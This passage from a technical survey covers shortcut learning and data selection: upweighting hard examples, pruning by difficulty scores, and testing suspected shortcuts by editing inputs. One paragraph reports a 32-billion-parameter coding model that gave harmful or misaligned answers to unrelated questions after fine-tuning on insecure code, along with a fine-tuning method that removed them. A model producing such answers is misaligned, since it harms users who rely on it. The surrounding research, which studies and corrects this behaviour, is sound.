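The contents of the error sets help explain why. On Waterbirds, E contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of E, which implies that E had only about 257 images. On MNLI, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word. These made up 1.0% of the training set and only 2.2% of E, which must have contained roughly 30% of all the training pairs. The bag-of-words model's forgettable examples had the same weakness, with few extra pairs in which a negation word appears without a contradiction.

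Liu and colleagues also replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. So the first model was useful because it picked the right mix of groups, and which images it picked from each group mattered little. A selection method for this purpose can work with noisy scores for individual examples, as long as it picks the groups in the right proportions.

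The main drawback is that someone still has to label groups in a validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings such as λ and when to stop training the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, just 119 images with group labels worked as well as the full validation set, but half as many gave a worst-group accuracy of only 76.0%. Labeling even a few images requires knowing the spurious feature.

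Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues needed no group labels to define their set, since each example was either forgettable or not. They point out that ranking examples by final loss would require choosing a cutoff, and that finding the best one would require data like HANS. However, they compared their weak models by HANS accuracy, which uses the same kind of information.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks or disappears with a better pretrained model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retested Just Train Twice on MNLI with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining. HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.2% with BERT but fell from 74.5% to 72.5% with RoBERTa. For both models, the change in accuracy on the worst of the six MNLI groups was well within the variation between runs (62.1% to 62.5% for BERT and 71.3% to 70.1% for RoBERTa).

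This may be because a better model makes fewer mistakes from relying on a simple shortcut, so a larger share of its errors are on examples that are hard for other reasons. Ravuru and Srivastava left CivilComments out of this test because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, which they considered too few to upweight. Using a deliberately weak first model, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did, might avoid both problems.

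(BERT's starting accuracy on HANS was 52.4% here and 62.9% in the earlier experiments, so HANS results depend heavily on training details. One shouldn't compare the final figures across the two papers.)

On image data, Just Train Twice still clearly beats ordinary training, but newer methods do better. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA for Just Train Twice, compared with 90.9% and 90.4% for the paper's own method, POTER. POTER gives more weight to training examples that resemble minority examples from a validation set with group labels, and does not use the model's errors. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital data, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 71.9% for Just Train Twice and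 76.2% for Group DRO.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem for two-round methods. Jo and colleagues tested AFR, which trains a network once, then retrains its last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9%, while POTER's fell from 90.9% to 85.3%. Just Train Twice should be vulnerable in the same way, since flipping 10% of the labels would create about 480 mislabeled images, nearly twice the size of its error set on the original data. It therefore makes sense to check for wrong labels before the second round, although some researchers would delete the hard examples altogether.

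Choosing models and settings can also become unreliable when the validation data has too few minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026) found this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* when they tested several correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. They didn't test Just Train Twice, but it depends on the same kind of validation data.

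The text experiments above use models far smaller than current language models, and some work on larger models has taken a different approach. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a 32-billion-parameter coding model that gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its method, GRASP, changes the weight updates during fine-tuning and needs neither a second round nor labels for the unwanted feature. GRASP removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. It is not yet known whether a second round on forgotten examples would help such a model.

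### Checking a suspected shortcut by editing the input

A forgetting record can show that certain features are more or less common among forgotten examples, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues knew from earlier research to count word overlap and negation, but someone with a new dataset would have to guess what to count. A difference in frequency could also have another cause, such as some pairs being harder to judge. Finally, the record describes what the weak model forgot, while the person usually wants to know about the model they intend to use.

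A more direct test is to remove the suspected feature from an input, keep the correct answer the same, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this for MNLI in four steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a pair has the pattern. This gave 625 candidates.
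2. **Filter.** A program removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Ten patterns remained at the end of this step.
3. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone. A second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without being told the intended label, and the edit counts only if the two agree.
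4. **Measure.** The classifier under test processes both versions. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

In one example, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas. The second denies this, using "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o changed the second sentence to say that the temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style is "unknown", and removed "all" from the first. The pair is still a contradiction, so a model that classifies it by meaning should be about as confident as before.

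This example also shows how an edit can miss a negation. The code looks for "can't" and "not" but doesn't include "cannot", so it treats the negation as removed when one is still there. If this happens often, the test will underestimate how much a model relies on negation.

Nine of the ten patterns passed the test on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

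| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
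| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

BERT and RoBERTa therefore both use the two features that stood out in the forgetting records, word overlap and negation, as shortcuts. RoBERTa didn't measurably rely on three of the patterns that BERT used, so it makes sense to test the model one plans to deploy.

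Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation words, but this test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculated that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so "not confirmed" here means that the result was inconclusive.

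In film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly associated with the label, but removing them while keeping the review's overall opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. This makes sense because such words are relevant to the task, and the rest of an edited review still expresses the same opinion. Someone who looked only at the association might have tried to correct a model that was working properly.

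The method has several other limits:

- **Changed labels.** A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. For MNLI and similar pairs, it was 45 of 50. When an edit changes the correct answer, the prediction *should* change, and the test will wrongly count this as reliance on a shortcut.
- **Several patterns at once.** The edit to the temple example removed four patterns together. The measured change is therefore an upper limit for each one.
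- **Patterns that code can't express.** A line of code can count words or compare lengths, but it can't reliably recognize a topic or a writing style.

A full run costs about $10 in model fees, so cost is rarely a reason to skip the test. One can also make control edits, which change about as many words but leave the suspected feature in place. If these edits change the prediction just as much, the rewriting itself is probably causing the change.

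Knowing the shortcut can also make it easier to counter. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to train BERT with a method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut-only model can solve. The resulting model reached 65.0% on HANS, compared with 58.2% for Just Train Twice.

Editing the input also works as a test for shortcuts when there is no record of which examples a model forgot. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) asked Llama-70B, without fine-tuning, to extract information about drug use from clinical notes. The model falsely reported drug use in 66% of the notes that mentioned drinking and 61% of those that mentioned smoking. To test whether those mentions caused the mistakes, the researchers removed them from the notes and ran the model again. They suspect that the association comes from pretraining. People who only use the finished model can't record which examples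 it forgot during that stage.

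## Which examples to remove when the data contain a shortcut

Second-round fine-tuning and Just Train Twice give a model extra training on the examples it finds hard, because many of those contradict its shortcut. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) also aims to weaken shortcuts, but by deleting hard examples. Each approach worked in its own experiments. Both can be right because the kind of example that is hardest depends on how strong the shortcut is.

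### A line drawn on 100 images

Mulchandani and Kim wanted to know which of the examples with a spurious feature teach a network to rely on it. They first calculated every image's EL2N score after 10 epochs of training on ordinary CIFAR-10. Because this dataset has no significant shortcut, the score reflects how hard the core feature is to learn. Then they chose 100 images from one class, drew the same vertical line down the middle of each, and trained a new network. The 100 images were 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set, and no other training image had the line.

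To measure how much the network relied on the line, they drew it on every test image of a different class and counted how many the network then misclassified as the class that had the line in training. When the 100 training images with the line were the easiest in their class, the network misclassified almost none of the test images, even if the line was wide and easy to learn. When they were the hardest, it misclassified nearly all of them. For training images of intermediate difficulty, mistakes increased faster than difficulty.

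With the easy images, the network relied on the line in the first half of training but not later. With the hard images, its reliance stayed the same or kept growing.

The errors on the marked images probably explain the difference. In a simple classifier, each marked image strengthens the link between the line and the class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier already gives the correct class. Over the 100 marked images, the values of 1 − p add up to 1 if p is 0.99 for each image, and to 70 if p is 0.30. No training image from another class has the line, so no example directly weakens the link.

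They repeated the experiment with text. They took all pairs with negation words out of MNLI and added the word "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, out of 57,498. Then they added "never" to test pairs with the other two labels and measured accuracy on the worse of the two groups:

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pairs with "never" | 67.4% |
| "Never" added to the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
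| "Never" added to the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features don't contribute to the shortcut. The text result supports this less clearly, because the easy examples still caused a 12-point drop, though the hard ones caused a much larger drop.

They also tested a more natural shortcut by training a classifier for gender on CelebA photographs. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses but none of the women did, so the network tended to classify women with glasses as men. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses and hardly changed overall accuracy. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, didn't help, because the few hard examples that remained were enough to teach the network the shortcut.

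Just Train Twice could not have upweighted women with glasses, because the training set had none. But deleting some of the examples that teach the shortcut is still possible.

### Strong and weak shortcuts

Deleting only the hardest examples of men with glasses requires knowing which examples show them. Without that information, one has to delete the hardest examples of every kind, and whether this works depends on how hard the examples with the spurious feature are compared with the rest.

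Mulchandani and Kim made two more versions of CIFAR-10 in which they drew the line on random images of one class. In one version, the line was a strong shortcut, much easier to learn than the core feature, and almost all the marked images ended up in the easier half of the ranking. In the other, the line was a weak shortcut, only slightly easier to learn than the core feature, and the marked images were spread evenly over the ranking. The weak shortcut still caused the network to move 13.8% of the marked test images to the wrong class, compared with 58.0% for the strong one.

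A spurious feature is easier to learn if many examples have it, if it takes up much of the image, and if it always looks the same. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a stronger correlation with the label also made a shortcut easier to learn.

When the shortcut is weak, deleting the hardest 10% of each class removes roughly a tenth of the examples with the spurious feature. The deleted examples have the hardest core features and contribute most to the model learning the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim found that deleting a small share of the hardest examples was enough on CelebA and on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in which skis and dog sleds both tend to appear with snow, trees and people.

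Pruning by forgetting counts or EL2N usually removes easy examples and keeps the hard ones from which a model learns a weak shortcut. Removing 30% of the data this way makes their share of the training set about 1.4 times as large.

When the shortcut is strong, the network can easily classify even a hard-to-recognize bird by using the spurious feature. The examples ranked hardest are then mostly bias-conflicting ones, which the network needs. Waterbirds has 240 bias-conflicting examples among its 4,795 images, so deleting the hardest 10% (480 images) could remove all of them.

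Fazla and Hashemi's results show how much damage this can do. They ranked the images in four datasets by EL2N, removed the fifth with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. The datasets were Waterbirds; colored MNIST, in which 99.5% of the digits have the color that goes with their class; MetaShift, with cats and dogs indoors or outdoors; and UrbanCars-B, with city and country cars on city or country backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

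| Dataset | All data | Hardest 20% removed | Easiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 28.6% | 81.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 0.0% | 55.5% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 32.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the hardest images lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, severely on three of them. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 94.8%.

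### Deleting with group labels

For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels. They prune the hardest examples only from groups in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, such as waterbirds on water. For weak shortcuts, according to their slides, they prune the hardest examples regardless of group.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MNLI, where the spurious feature was negation words, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9% and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Just Train Twice had lower worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but it doesn't need group labels for the training set. Group DRO, which does need them, did slightly better on MNLI.

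It is unclear how much of the improvement on Waterbirds came from deleting the *hardest* bias-aligned images. Mulchandani and Kim also pruned until both classes had the same number of images, and any large cut to the bias-aligned groups raises the share of bias-conflicting images. Fazla and Hashemi tested a simpler rule, keeping all the bias-conflicting images and filling the rest of the subset with random bias-aligned ones. Training on 10% of Waterbirds chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.7%. Training details differ between the two papers, but there is no sign that ranking by difficulty was better than random choice once the groups were known. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the images in their error set with random ones from the same groups.

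### When the spurious feature dominates

Fazla and Hashemi also worked out when a shortcut is strong enough to make bias-conflicting examples rank among the hardest. They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a spurious feature a that is either +1 or −1. A share α of the examples is bias-aligned, meaning that a = y. The core feature has strength β_c and the spurious feature has strength β_s. A feature is stronger if the network learns it faster.

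At the start of training, every example pushes the network to connect its features with its label. The core feature always agrees with the label, so all these pushes point the same way. The spurious feature agrees on a share α of the examples and disagrees on the other 1 − α, so the net push is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The network's output for the correct class, measured against the other class, therefore starts to change at these rates:

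- bias-aligned examples: ½β_c + ½β_s(2α − 1)
- bias-conflicting examples: ½β_c − ½β_s(2α − 1)

The second rate is negative if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

In that case, the network at first gets worse on bias-conflicting examples while it improves on the others. Their result on early losses, described earlier, depends on this condition.

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so 2α − 1 = 0.9 and the condition holds if the background is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. The condition is harder to meet for a gender classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women, where 10% of the men and none of the women wear glasses. If men with glasses and women without them count as bias-aligned, α is (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55, so 2α − 1 is only 0.1 and glasses would have to be more than ten times as strong as the core features.

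The table shows the rates for a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature (β_s = 2, β_c = 1):

| α | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Where the bias-conflicting examples fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 | −0.4 | at the hard end |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0 | on the borderline |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.4 | mixed in with the others |

With α = 0.55, both groups improve at similar rates, so a difficulty score taken early in training would mostly reflect other differences between the examples. That matches the even spread Mulchandani and Kim saw with weak shortcuts.

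The condition helps predict what a difficulty score will measure, and so which end of the ranking is safe to cut, but not whether the finished network will rely on the shortcut. The line on 100 CIFAR-10 images was far too rare to dominate early training, yet it made the network misclassify nearly all the marked test images when the 100 images were hard.

The proof depends on several simplifying assumptions:

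- The network is infinitely wide, which makes its training much easier to describe mathematically, and its average output before training is zero.
- Separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, with no shared weights.
- Each feature is equally strong in every example.
- The result covers only an initial period of training, and the proof doesn't say how long that period is.

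The glasses example stretches the model further, because it treats the absence of glasses as a feature as strong as their presence.

Fazla and Hashemi relax the assumption of equal strength in a second version. The network then gets worse at first on a bias-conflicting example k if

β_s,k × S > β_c,k × C,

where C is the sum of the core strengths over the whole dataset and S is the sum of the spurious strengths, with bias-conflicting examples counted as negative. A waterbird on land can therefore be easy from the start if the bird is very clear and the forest behind it is faint. So even with a strong shortcut, the hard end won't contain all the bias-conflicting examples.

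They also trained a small linear model on artificial data and report that its behavior changed where the condition predicts. (The inputs in this test had sizes β_c and β_s. In a linear model, the strength that matters for the theory is the square of the input's size, so I would expect the boundary at β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c², and the test is only rough support.)

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a more complicated core feature, where the correct label depends on a combination of inputs, alongside a simpler spurious feature. The paper proves that the spurious feature eventually dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. It also points out that Just Train Twice assumes the network learns spurious features faster than core ones, which may not hold for the weak shortcuts above.

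### Scoring the shortcut and the task separately

A single difficulty score can't show whether an example is easy because of the bird or the background. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks to calculate two scores without group labels.

The first network is meant to learn the shortcut. It trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch every example gets a new weight:

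weight = exp(−loss / median loss).

An example with a loss near zero gets a weight of almost 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with twice the median loss gets 0.14. Low-loss examples therefore count more in the next epoch, which makes the network rely more on the shortcut. An example's average loss over these epochs is its spurious score. A high score suggests that the shortcut doesn't work for that example.

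The second network trains for the full number of epochs while the first stays frozen. During training, the program adds the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before calculating the loss. Suppose the first network gives a gull over the sea a 95% probability of being a waterbird. The combined prediction is already good, so the second network has little to learn from that image. If the first network gives a gull in front of a forest only 5%, the second has to favor "waterbird" by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to bring the combined prediction to fifty-fifty. It can do that only by learning about the bird. The second network's own average loss is the core score.

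On Waterbirds, one can check the scores against the losses of networks trained on only the birds or only the backgrounds. The spurious scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the average losses of the background-only networks and 0.57 with those of the bird-only networks, where 1 would mean the same pattern. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the similarity between those scores and the losses of the bird-only networks was 0.92.

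To choose a subset, the program divides the examples into two clusters by their losses in the first network. It keeps the cluster with high spurious scores, sampling from it at random if it is too large, and fills the remaining places from the other cluster. If the subset is at least 40% of the data, it fills them with the examples that have the lowest core scores, which leaves out those with an easy shortcut and a hard core feature. For smaller subsets, it draws evenly from 50 levels of core difficulty, because taking only the easiest examples would leave too little variety.

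These are the worst-group accuracies with 10% of the data:

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | Two-stage scores, 10% | All bias-conflicting plus random others, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

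The results in the last column require group labels, but the two-stage scores did about as well or better without them. Keeping the hardest 10% by EL2N worked on Waterbirds but failed badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. When Fazla and Hashemi kept the hardest 40%, worst-group accuracy on those two datasets was 75.5% and 73.3%, better than with all the data. So the failures seem to have come partly from extreme pruning, which also caused problems in datasets without a known shortcut.

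Much of the improvement probably comes from a better balance between groups. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so if the method finds all 240 bias-conflicting ones, they make up half the subset. In a subset with 80% of the data, they would make up only about 6%, and worst-group accuracy at that size was 83.7%, 2.5 points higher than with the full training set.

The results at 10% are also weak evidence for removing examples with hard core features. At that size, the program draws from all levels of core difficulty on three of the datasets. The exception is colored MNIST, where Fazla and Hashemi always took the examples with the lowest core scores because the scores for digits didn't vary enough. The method also beat random choice within groups by the most on that dataset.

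The smaller dataset doesn't save training time in these experiments. Calculating the scores takes about 1.1 ordinary training runs. Fazla and Hashemi then trained on the subset for ten times as many epochs, so the final run had as many steps as a run on the full dataset. The total is about 2.1 ordinary runs, though others could reuse the subset. Subsets chosen with one network design also improved worst-group accuracy for three other designs.

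### A shortcut that is easy in one class and hard in the other

In text, the same phrase can make some examples easier and others harder. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a sexism-detection dataset with 1,269 sexist and 8,272 non-sexist training examples. Phrases comparing men and women, or containing "women should", were more common in the sexist class.

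"Women are more easily influenced than men are" was among the easiest sexist examples, and "Men are just as easily influenced by others as women are" was among the hardest non-sexist ones. Many of the hard non-sexist examples were sexist sentences that people had edited slightly to reverse the label. The dataset's creators had added them to stop models from relying on such phrases.

The average EL2N scores show the same pattern. Sexist examples with shortcut phrases averaged 0.74, compared with 0.79 for all sexist examples. Non-sexist examples with such phrases averaged 0.30, compared with 0.13 for all non-sexist examples. Ranking the whole dataset together mixes these two effects with the difference in difficulty between the classes.

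The researchers then removed easy or hard examples from each class and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the rest. The table shows results with 30% of each class removed according to EL2N. The scores are macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight regardless of size. EXIST is a separate sexism dataset.

| Removed from sexist class | Removed from non-sexist class | BERT, original dataset | BERT, EXIST | RoBERTa, original dataset | RoBERTa, EXIST |
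|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 73.4 | 40.5 | 82.0 | 48.5 |
| easy | easy | 52.9 | 35.9 | 73.4 | 40.2 |
| easy | hard | 78.2 | 58.2 | 78.8 | 64.5 |
| hard | easy | 66.2 | 36.9 | 81.7 | 45.4 |
| hard | hard | 76.6 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 61.2 |

Removing hard non-sexist examples improved results on EXIST, whichever sexist examples were removed with them. This is surprising because the hard non-sexist examples contradict the shortcut, so the usual advice would be to keep them.

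One possible reason is that the models weren't labeling enough text as sexist. A model that always answers "not sexist" would score about 34 on EXIST, and BERT trained on all the data scored only 40.5. Removing non-sexist sentences that resemble sexist ones makes a model more likely to label text as sexist, which can raise the score without weakening the shortcut. RoBERTa, which did better than BERT before the removal, lost about 3 points on the original dataset. Neither model improved significantly on HateCheck, a set of hand-written test cases.

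These results are good evidence for examining difficulty separately for each class, but much weaker evidence for deleting edited examples added to counter a shortcut.

### If the strength of the shortcut is unknown

To check a suspected spurious feature, one can mark the examples that contain it in a sample of the training data and see where they fall in each class's difficulty ranking. Suppose 200 examples in a class have the feature. If they are spread evenly, each quarter of the ranking should contain about 50 of them, give or take about 6 by chance. In MNLI, Mulchandani and Kim found almost half of the examples with the spurious feature in the easiest quarter and only 15% in the hardest, which would be nearly 100 and 30 out of 200. This pattern points to a strong shortcut, so the hardest examples should be kept in the training data.

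An even spread can mean either a weak shortcut or no shortcut, so the next step is to test whether the model uses the feature. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) add the suspected pattern to test images. Their "spurious score" is the share of these images for which the probability of the associated class rises by more than a set amount, such as 0.1 with ten classes. In their experiments, putting the pattern in one to three of at least 50,000 training images could be enough to raise the score significantly, at least when the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image.

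If the feature is evenly spread and the spurious score is high, it makes sense to try removing the hardest few percent of each class, after checking them for rare cases. But this may miss a shortcut that comes from only three images, since those images could be anywhere in the ranking. Yang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the inputs or penalizing large weights reduced reliance on such rare patterns.

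Choosing which examples to remove is harder when the spurious feature is unknown. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) groups the examples in each class by the network's outputs in the first one or two epochs, and measures how clearly the groups separate. Clear separation into a large and a small group suggests a strong shortcut. However, the researchers used validation data with group labels to choose exactly when to group the examples.

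Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids that choice by waiting until training has finished. He blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes, on the theory that the network memorized them individually and so classifies them less robustly. On Waterbirds, this flagged 169 of the 240 bias-conflicting images and 293 others. Giving the flagged and unflagged images in each class equal weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

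Kumar tested only one dataset with one seed. Blurring also suits Waterbirds particularly well, because it removes fine details of the bird but leaves the color of the background. If the shortcut were a small watermark, blurring could remove the shortcut instead and cause the method to flag the wrong images.

These methods can support a decision to give some examples more weight, but they can't rule out a weak shortcut. It is more informative to train three models, one on all the data, one without the hardest 10% of each class, and one with those examples counted twice, and then compare them on a few hundred test examples that have group labels. EL2N rankings alone can't replace this trial, because Dharmasiri and colleagues compared selection methods on ten datasets and found that EL2N rankings don't reliably give high worst-group accuracy.

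Without such test examples, it is safer to keep the hardest training examples, except those with confirmed wrong labels. If the shortcut is weak, keeping them will leave the model with a fault it already had. If the shortcut is strong, deleting the hardest fifth could do as much damage as it did on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell by more than 50 points.

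## Choosing a subset for fine-tuning a language model

Most of the pruning results so far come from image classifiers trained from scratch on one dataset. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning, so it may need only a small part of the new data. But it is fine-tuned for just a few epochs, so there is little forgetting to count, and researchers have mostly ranked the examples in other ways.

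### Easy, ambiguous and hard examples

*Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, describes each training example with two numbers. Confidence is the mean probability that the model gives the true label over all epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard examples are low on both, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

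Here are four invented examples from a task with two classes, where a probability above 0.5 means a correct answer:

| Example | Probability of the true label, epochs 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Wavering | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Learned steadily | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
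| Hard | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | never learned |

Variability and the forgetting count measure different things. The steadily learned example has the highest variability of the four, although the model never forgets it.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on test data from other sources. The easy examples, which were the largest group, helped the model learn the task in the first place. The hard ones often had wrong labels.

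### Letting the scores set the size of the subset

The best number of examples to keep after ranking them by variability depends on the task. Tayaranian, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pruning of Fine-Tuning Datasets for Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that RoBERTa-large lost almost no accuracy when fine-tuned on 27% of MNLI, but lost more than 5% when fine-tuned on the same share of RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

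Their method sets the subset's size automatically. They fine-tune the model six times, for three epochs each, and count the runs in which it classifies an example correctly at *every* epoch. This count is the example's H-score, which ranges from 0 to 6. They drop the examples that score 0 or 6 and keep the rest.

An example can have an H-score of 0 even if the model learned it. For example, it scores 0 if the model gets it wrong in the first epoch of each run and right from then on, although it is unforgettable by Toneva and colleagues' definition. Tayaranian and colleagues also tried a version of the score that gives a point for such runs. It produced smaller subsets and clearly lower accuracy, though the smaller size may explain part of the drop.

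They tested the method on five language tasks with RoBERTa-large and OPT350M, a small text-generating model that they fitted with a classification layer. The subsets contained 33% of the data on average, and performance was 0.1% *higher* than with the full datasets. The sizes varied a lot between models. For RACE, the method kept 62% of the examples for RoBERTa-large and 22% for OPT350M. (A small subset can mean that a model finds most of the data easy, but also that it finds most of it too hard.)

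Examples scored 0 lowered accuracy most when the subset contained few easy ones. On MNLI, OPT350M reached 81% accuracy when trained on examples scored 1 to 4. Adding those scored 0 lowered this to 43%, while adding those scored 5 instead raised it to 83%. When the subset included the examples scored 6, accuracy stayed close to that of full training, whatever else the subset contained. This fits the earlier finding that BERT did badly when trained only on its forgettable examples.

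It may also explain why subsets with the highest variability did poorly in the same experiments. Many of those examples had scores of 0 or 1, and accuracy sometimes fell suddenly as the subsets got smaller. Random subsets were much more reliable and usually came close to the H-score subsets.

The method has two drawbacks. It needs six complete fine-tuning runs, so by the formula given earlier, pruning would save time only after about nine models had been trained on the subset. Also, the examples with a score of 0 probably include many that contradict a shortcut. Tayaranian and colleagues didn't use adversarial tests such as HANS and warn that their models could do worse on them. A model trained on the subset may therefore match full training on the ordinary MNLI test but rely more on word overlap.

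### When the output is text

Counting forgetting events requires a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model got an example right. But when a model writes a summary or an explanation, many different wordings may be equally good. Requiring an exact match would count nearly every long example as never learned. An example could instead count as learned when the probability the model assigns to the reference text passes some threshold, but the number of forgetting events would then depend on the threshold.

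Confidence and variability don't need a threshold. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, adapt them by replacing the probability of the label with an average probability per token (a word or part of a word). If the reference answer has n tokens y₁ to yₙ and x is the input, the value for epoch e is

qₑ = [pₑ(y₁ | x) × pₑ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × pₑ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]^(1/n).

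Confidence is again the mean of qₑ over the epochs, and variability its standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.216, and its cube root is 0.6. If the cube root rises to 0.7 and then 0.8 in the next two epochs, confidence is 0.7 and variability is about 0.08. Without the root, long answers would look hard just because their products include more numbers below 1.

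Averaging over tokens can also hide a low probability on the token that determines the answer. If a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token solution a probability of 0.99 and the decisive number a probability of 0.01, the geometric mean is about 0.90. The example looks easy even though the model would almost always get the answer wrong.

### Five difficulty scores against random selection

Pandia and colleagues tested whether such scores help when fine-tuning larger language models. They used Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), and three sets of multiple-choice questions: Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) and CosmosQA (reading comprehension). They chose these question sets because fine-tuning clearly improved accuracy on them. For example, it raised Llama 3's accuracy on CosmosQA from 60.6% to 85.3%.

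They calculated five scores for every training example and always kept the hardest ones:

| Score | What it measures | Which examples count as hard | Cost of scoring, relative to perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 divided by the average token probability | high | 1 |
| Confidence | mean token probability over the epochs | low | 9 |
| Variability | spread of that probability over the epochs | high | 9 |
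| VoG | how much the gradients with respect to the input vary between epochs | high | 9 |
| PVI | how much the input helps the model predict the answer | low | 18 |

Perplexity takes a single pass over the data. The others require fine-tuning on the full dataset, and PVI requires this twice, once with the inputs and once with empty inputs.

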